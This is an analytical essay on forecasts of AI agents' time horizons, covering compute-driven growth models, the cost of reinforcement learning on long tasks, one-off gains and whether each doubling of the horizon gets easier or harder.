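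Outsiders can't check the split. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much.

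The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano offer a different explanation. As Naam summarises their analysis, faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, and they leave open how much of it came from AI. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors. OpenAI researchers told the company that the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra still came mainly from people, although agents helped carry them out.

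The shape of Anthropic's curve is also ambiguous. Its public models alone could show a single jump at Mythos, with the same rate of growth before and after. METR also had scores for unreleased models, and a jump alone fits poorly once those are included. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits the data quite well.

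Mythos belongs to a family of larger models than Opus. If much of the acceleration came from a jump when model size increased, a bigger pre-training run is a natural explanation, and the jump would be a one-off gain. The steeper slope afterwards fits better with AI helping research, but the evidence for that slope is only a few models released over several months.

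## Growth models and arguments about tasks longer than a day

In March 2026, METR put the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, which is about two working days. Reaching a working month of 167 hours would take another 3.4 doublings. The leading agent would get there in about 10 months (January 2027) at 88.6 days per doubling, or about 22 months (January 2028) at 196.5 days. It would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in late 2027 at the faster rate, or at the end of 2029 at the slower one. All four dates would be earlier if Mythos's true horizon was longer than 16 hours.

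These dates are based on the assumption that doubling the time horizon is no harder at 100 hours than at one hour. It may well be harder, because training an agent on long tasks takes more compute per attempt, and compute may soon grow more slowly. Some forecasters instead expect doublings to get easier as tasks get longer.

### A model in which compute sets the pace

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derive a direct link between the growth of horizons and the growth of compute. They first assume that the time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by A, a measure of how efficiently algorithms use that compute:

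Y = F(A × C)

They then assume that A improves through experiments, and borrow an equation that economists use for the production of ideas:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute spent on experiments, and λ sets how much extra experiments help. A positive β means improvements get harder to find as algorithms get better.

Dividing both sides by A shows that A's growth rate is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If E grows quickly, this ratio rises and A speeds up, until the top and the bottom of the ratio grow equally fast. From then on,

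growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

At the pace compute has been growing, most of this adjustment takes only months. Now let ε be the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when A × C rises by 1%. Then

growth of Y = ε × (growth of C + growth of A)

If training and experiments each keep a fixed share of a company's research compute, C and E both grow at the same rate g, so

growth of Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × g

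Growth here means the rate at which a quantity's logarithm rises, so half of fourfold a year is twofold a year.

From 2019 to 2025, horizons and research compute both grew at roughly constant rates, which in this model requires ε to have been constant too. If ε stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute also halves that of horizons. A company whose horizons doubled every 196.5 days would then need 393 days per doubling, and going from 16 hours to a month would take 44 months instead of 22.

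To test whether ε is constant, the researchers compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. On a logarithmic plot, horizons rose with training compute in a nearly straight line, with an ε of about 0.45. At that value, ten times as much compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long, or 1.5 doublings. The line bends slightly at the top, though, and the data are thin. The researchers, who don't consider the test decisive, inferred Qwen's horizons from other benchmarks and measured Llama's less carefully than METR usually does.

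### How long a compute slowdown would delay a working month

OpenAI's spending projections imply that its compute will grow at about the old pace until roughly 2028 and more slowly after that. Using these projections in the model delays the one-month horizon from 2029 to 2033. For a one-month horizon at an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the progress needed to reach them comes after the slowdown.

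Epoch AI gives a reason to expect such a slowdown. It estimates that every tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year between planning an expansion and using it. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately, but a large data centre takes one to three years and a new chip factory takes four or five. At its current growth rate, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI estimates that the longer waits would delay it until around 2035.

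The results from 2026 make the four-year delay look too long. Starting from 16 hours in March 2026, the horizon would reach one month by January 2028 even at the slow doubling time, around when OpenAI's projected slowdown begins. The delay for the 80% horizon is more plausible. METR's chart put Mythos's 80% horizon at about three hours, 5.8 doublings short of a month, and at the slow rate it wouldn't reach a month until 2029.

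A version of the model in which ε falls as compute grows is less plausible. It delays the one-week horizon by seven years instead of two. A 40-hour week is only 1.3 doublings beyond 16 hours, so growth would have to almost stop to cause that delay.

The basic model leaves out research labour, human or AI. When Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers, with OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth slows horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. A rough calculation with the same formula suggests that if compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, effective research labour would have to grow about 6.7-fold a year to keep horizons on the old trend. Companies can't hire people that fast, but AI agents might conceivably add labour that quickly. The researchers say their forecast holds only until AI can keep improving itself without more compute.

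### A speed-up without faster growth in compute

Whitfill and colleagues fit a single trend to the years up to 2025, so they don't try to explain why growth sped up in 2024. Their model makes the speed-up look odd. OpenAI's research compute and its models' horizons grew at nearly the same rate, so 17-fold annual growth in horizons should have required about 17-fold annual growth in compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute spending grew only about 2.2-fold between mid-2024 and mid-2025. Chips also got cheaper, but not by nearly enough to make up the difference.

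In the model, growth can speed up in two ways. A company can shift compute from experiments to training, although this affects growth only while the shares are changing. Alternatively, A can rise faster than the model would predict from experiments alone, because somebody has found a much better use for the same compute, such as large-scale RL.

In both cases, growth returns to the pace of compute once the change is complete, as the one-off explanation predicts. Taken literally, the equations also imply that A would drift back towards its old path after a sudden gain, because the next improvements would be harder to find, and that the company would lose its lead within a year or so. That seems too pessimistic for RL, which gave researchers a new stage of training to improve and probably made some new ideas easier to find.

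The model is therefore a good argument that the fast trend needs a source other than growing compute, but it can't show that no such source exists. A is whatever compute doesn't explain, so it would also include any future surprise.

### Fewer graded attempts on longer tasks

Long tasks are also a problem for RL itself. The model learns from graded attempts, and the number it can make from a given amount of compute depends on how long each attempt is:

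graded attempts = tokens generated in training / (tokens per hour of human work × task length in hours)

If tokens grow in proportion to task length, a task ten times longer gives a tenth as many graded attempts.

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Ord estimates that an attempt at a hard reasoning problem took over 10,000 tokens in the o1 era. He guesses that o3 needed about a million output tokens for a task that takes a human an hour and a half. The next table extends his figures in proportion to task length. The last column shows how many attempts fit into two trillion tokens, Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-R1's whole RL stage.

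| Task | Tokens per attempt | Attempts from two trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning problem, o1 era | 10,000 | 200 million |
| 1.5 hours of human work | 1 million | 2 million |
| 16 hours | 11 million | About 190,000 |
| One working month | 111 million | About 18,000 |

A model also learns little from each attempt, because a pass or fail carries at most one bit of information, and it carries that much only when the model succeeds half the time. Ord estimates that each token in pre-training offers about three bits. He cites the writer Steve Newman, who points out that an agent training on month-long projects would get only one bit from each month of work.

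Most of the problem comes from the length of the attempts rather than the low success rate. If success falls with task length as it did for o3, an agent with a 16-hour horizon would complete about 11% of month-long tasks, and each result would still provide about half a bit of information.

Greenblatt guesses that one long attempt costs $0.10 to $1, and that a company might make 100 to 1,000 attempts per task. A reader of the forum copy of his post points to a higher estimate of $7.50 per attempt, for 500,000 tokens at $15 per million. At that price per token, an attempt at a month-long task would cost about $1,700. With the 320 attempts per task in the higher estimate, training on one month-long task would cost over $500,000, and $1 billion would pay for about 1,900 such tasks. A company's own cost per token is probably well below $15 per million, and it has been falling, but even a few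 thousand tasks is a small training set.

Ord notes that his figures are only an upper limit on how much a model could learn from a result. Knowing whether a program works is also more useful than knowing the exact wording of a hasty forum comment. The Hilton study found that the resources an attempt requires don't by themselves flatten the training curve.

### What experiments on long tasks have found

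Longer tasks also seem to make training harder, apart from their higher cost. *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, describes experiments on tasks that had the same rules and required the same reasoning, and differed only in the number of actions they took. Longer sequences alone made reinforcement learning severely unstable. The model rarely found a successful sequence, and when it did, the result revealed little about which actions had mattered.

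Shortening the tasks made training stable again. Models trained on the shortened tasks also did better on longer versions they hadn't trained on. If agents at the largest companies generalise in the same way, a developer can train mostly on day-long tasks and still improve its agents on week-long ones, and the table above overstates the compute needed.

In *H1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) train models on long problems made by chaining together existing short ones. They increase the length in stages and don't need people to label the individual steps. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time would complete a 20-step chain in about 1% of attempts, so starting with such chains would waste nearly all the compute. The same model would complete a three-step chain about half the time, and could learn from those chains before moving on to longer ones. Motwani and colleagues claim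 that with this staged approach, the training required grows polynomially with length rather than exponentially.

A developer can also grade parts of an attempt. If a month-long project has 100 milestones that a program can check, one attempt yields up to 100 results. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of work on long tasks, finds that training is moving towards giving credit for individual steps. But it concludes that no theory yet predicts how performance declines with task length, and it leaves open whether reliability on long tasks improves with scale at all.

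Chained maths problems are much better defined than a month of software work. In a real project, a bad design decision in the first week may pass every test until the third week, so rewarding checkable milestones can reinforce bad decisions. These methods show that RL can avoid some of the difficulty that longer tasks add to training, but not how much of it a company can avoid.

### Why progress had not slowed by 2026

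In *Blog prize for the big questions about AI*, Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, recalled the expectation that progress would slow, both because longer tasks give less reward per unit of compute and because companies couldn't repeat the enormous increase in RL compute from GPT-4 to o3. Progress had been fast anyway, and he offered prizes for the best explanation.

Timing may be part of the answer. While RL compute was catching up with pre-training compute, it grew perhaps a thousandfold a year and horizons grew 17-fold, so the number of graded attempts could have risen about 60-fold a year even if companies trained on ever longer tasks. Once RL compute grows only fourfold a year, lengthening tasks at the same rate would cut the number of attempts each year to about a quarter of the previous year's. The effect of longer tasks, which is fewer attempts for the same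 compute, would therefore have been almost unnoticeable until a company's RL compute matched its pre-training compute, which probably happened in 2026 for the leading companies.

In *Why hasn't longer-horizon training slowed AI progress?* (May 2026), the software engineer Sean Goedecke gives a different answer. He first argues that companies may be using their existing compute far more efficiently, mostly by removing mistakes. He repeats a story that OpenAI's first GPT-4 training run summed many small numbers in a format that was too imprecise. Fixing one such bug could plausibly outweigh the extra compute that longer tasks require.

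If tasks lengthen 17-fold and compute grows fourfold each year, RL would have to become a little over four times as efficient every year to keep the number of attempts constant. That is conceivable, since xAI claimed a sixfold gain for Grok 4 alone. But a company can fix each bug only once, and Greenblatt doubts that cleaning up a training run could be worth more than a fourfold increase in compute, which he equates to about half a year of progress. Fixing bugs could sustain the trend only if new mistakes kept appearing at larger scales. He thinks they do, because companies are always moving to larger clusters before they have mastered the last one.

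Goedecke also argues that people judge intelligence badly once a model is about as clever as they are, so progress might have slowed without anyone noticing. This problem affects METR's horizons much less than impressions from using a chatbot, because the horizons depend on whether a program passes its tests.

He also thinks that traits other than intelligence can make a model far more capable, and his main example is persistence. In an Apple study, models failed at the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the number of moves doubles with every added disk. Goedecke read the outputs and found that the models refused to write out hundreds of moves, although they could easily have written a program to generate them. He suspects that training on longer tasks taught later models that they could finish them.

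This fits METR's finding that half of o1's failures came from giving up too early. By the earlier estimate, the gain from fixing this was about one doubling. That gain is clearly one-off, because an agent that never gives up too early can't improve further by being more persistent. Goedecke says he doesn't know whether the underlying rate of progress has slowed.

### A steady trend made of one-off gains

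Even if persistence, bug fixes and RL are all one-off gains, the trend could continue as long as new ones keep arriving. Greenblatt makes this argument in Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), replying to people who expected better RL environments to push progress above the trend. He says that companies are always finding improvements of that size, and that the trend is the sum of them. Researchers inside a company see each advance as a breakthrough that should push progress above the trend, but without such advances progress would have fallen below it.

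He thinks only two advances in about 20 years broke the trend. The first was AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that made neural networks practical at scale. He more tentatively includes the pre-training of language models, which began with GPT-1. He thinks RL and reasoning models raised progress in 2025 somewhat above the trend but didn't break it.

In the two years of fast growth, horizons doubled 4.5 more times than they would have on the slow trend. To sustain the fast rate, companies would need a new source of gains that large every two years. Greenblatt expects a massive breakthrough only about once every ten years, though he would accept estimates from seven to 20. Another advance like RL may come soon if RL was an ordinary one, but if it was exceptional, the argument from successive gains supports a return to the slow trend.

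His own forecast was closer to the slow trend. In 2025, he extrapolated that horizons would reach one month in three years, which means doubling about every six months from GPT-5's 137 minutes. He was right that progress would continue, but horizons have grown considerably faster since then, and their pace in the first half-year was closer to what he had argued against.

A commenter on *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* agrees that some straight trend lines tend to stay straight but doubts that METR's is one of them. Without GPT-2 and GPT-3, METR's trend covered only about two years at the time, while the fall in solar power prices and the growth in transistors per chip have lasted decades. Those longer trends are also chosen in hindsight, since people remember the technologies that kept improving and rarely chart the ones that stalled.

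Greenblatt says he would change his mind and expect a slowdown if researchers had no promising ideas left for making AI more capable. He also thinks the supply of ideas has kept up only because companies have put exponentially more effort into finding them. His view is close to that of Whitfill and colleagues, since a company whose compute grows more slowly can run fewer experiments. Another commenter noticed that both of the trend-breaking advances Greenblatt cites depended on hardware, the first on graphics chips and the second on the money to connect thousands of them.

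### Where the next gain might come from

Larger pre-training runs are the most obvious candidate for replacing the gains from the RL catch-up. The slope from the Llama and Qwen models implies that a tenfold increase in training compute adds about 1.5 doublings, roughly twice the earlier estimate for the same increase in RL compute. The end of the RL catch-up could remove about 1.8 doublings a year, and replacing them would take 16 times more pre-training compute each year, on top of its usual growth. A company that had held pre-training down while it scaled RL, as OpenAI seems to have done, could manage that increase once but could hardly do so two years in a row.

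RL in new fields is another possible source of gains. In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, Toner asks which fields beyond maths and coding have hard problems whose answers a program can grade, and how far training on such problems improves other abilities. The second question matters more for time horizons because METR's tasks are mostly software work. Training a model to fill in spreadsheets or run a laboratory would lengthen its horizon only if it also made the model better at planning and checking its work.

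Ord expects RL training in one field to improve performance in others only a little, because he thinks it teaches narrow skills in great depth. His example is DeepMind's early game-playing AI systems, which often got worse at one game when they trained on another. But language models start from a far broader base than those systems, and the mixed results of Cheng, Huang and colleagues suggest that transfer depends a good deal on the model. If transfer is weak, training in new fields could make AI much more useful while adding little to METR's trend.

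Of the candidate causes of the speed-up, only AI help with research could renew itself, and Anthropic's record suggests that this help has begun to matter. For long tasks, the most relevant help is building training environments. Greenblatt estimated that engineers need a few days to make a good new class of environment, so an agent would need an 80% horizon of at least 24 hours to do it mostly alone. Mythos, with an 80% horizon of three hours, was three doublings short, which would take about nine months at the fast rate and 19 at the slow one. Greenblatt expects no sudden change when agents reach that point, because weaker agents already help people build environments.

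### Skills trained in advance and skills learned on the job

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, doubts that any supply of environments would be enough. He describes an industry that trains models in advance to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel, and argues that this would waste money if AI were about to learn on the job as people do. Otherwise, he argues, companies would have to train a model in advance in every skill it might need, and human-level AI would be further away than those companies claim.

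Patel describes a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that one could easily train a model to do that. Patel objects that the next laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that most jobs involve a hundred such small judgements a day, which vary from day to day. Employers value people partly because nobody has to build a training programme for each of these judgements.

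The objection is stronger for longer tasks. In a two-hour task, a newcomer can read everything needed at the start. Over a month, people learn which tests are unreliable, what the client really wants and why the last attempt at a redesign failed, which makes them faster. An agent whose weights don't change has to keep all of this in its notes or context.

Patel concedes that training common skills once is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn them again. A reader suggests in reply that a model with a long enough context could learn on the job just by taking notes and rereading them. The reader also imagines thousands of copies that notice which skills they lack, build environments for practicing them, and retrain. Such a system might need a thousand times more practice than a person for each skill and still learn faster overall.

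Training agents in advance has so far lengthened their time horizons more than Patel's argument would suggest, as he acknowledges when he asks why there has been no slowdown. But METR chooses tasks that a newcomer can do without knowing the project, so its horizons leave out most of the learning he has in mind. Even if an agent passed every month-long task that METR could write, he could still be right to doubt that it could do a month of work in a real company. He expects continual learning to improve gradually, as learning from context did after GPT-3, and to take another five to ten years to reach human level.

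### Whether each doubling gets easier or harder

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, released its *AI Futures Model* in December 2025. The model represents this disagreement as a number that users can set, which is how much easier or harder each doubling of the horizon is than the one before. It measures difficulty in effective compute and includes separate estimates for slower growth in compute and for AI's help with research.

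A simpler calculation in calendar time shows what the setting does. Start at 16 hours, let the first doubling take 88.6 days, and let every later one take 10% less or 10% more time than the last:

| Each doubling takes | Time to a one-month horizon | Time to a one-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 9 months | 15 months |
| The same time | 10 months | 20 months |
| 10% more time than the last | 11 months | 27 months |

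In the first row, the doubling times add up to 88.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 886 days, so the horizon becomes infinite after about 29 months.

The forecasters think something like this has to happen eventually. If AI systems outperform people on tasks of every length, no finite horizon can describe them. The earlier formula for recovering from errors, in which halving the share of unrepaired mistakes doubles the horizon, shows one way this could happen. If an agent repairs half of its mistakes and that share rises by 25 percentage points a year, the first doubling takes a year, the second six months and the third three months. But it's equally plausible that the last few mistakes are the hardest to notice, in which case each doubling would take longer than the one before.

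The dates depend heavily on whether doublings get easier or stay equally hard. With the settings of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, coding becomes fully automated in 2034 if every doubling is equally hard, about five years later than if they get easier. If doublings are equally hard but take four months each, as they seemed to in the RL era, the date is 2030. Kokotajlo prefers the version in which doublings get easier, for theoretical reasons.

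Even so, Kokotajlo didn't take the speed-up since 2024 as evidence that doublings were getting easier, because other benchmarks had sped up too and nobody expects those to grow to infinity. He thought the growth of RL compute was a more plausible cause, and expected horizons to return towards the long-run rate from about the end of 2025, as RL took up most of training. He still considered it possible that the speed-up was the first sign of easier doublings. The 2026 results have not shown the slowdown he expected, which makes that possibility somewhat more likely than it looked, though a new source of gains would explain the results equally well.

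METR's data are unlikely to settle the matter soon. The three rows of the table differ by only about two months up to a one-month horizon. That is less than one doubling time, and METR's estimate for a single model can be wrong by a factor of two. The rows differ clearly only on tasks of several months. Kokotajlo worried that by 2027 METR would have more or less given up measuring horizons, because long tasks are so expensive to build and time. At $120 an hour, four human attempts at one month-long task would cost about $80,000, and 30 such tasks would cost $2.4 million.
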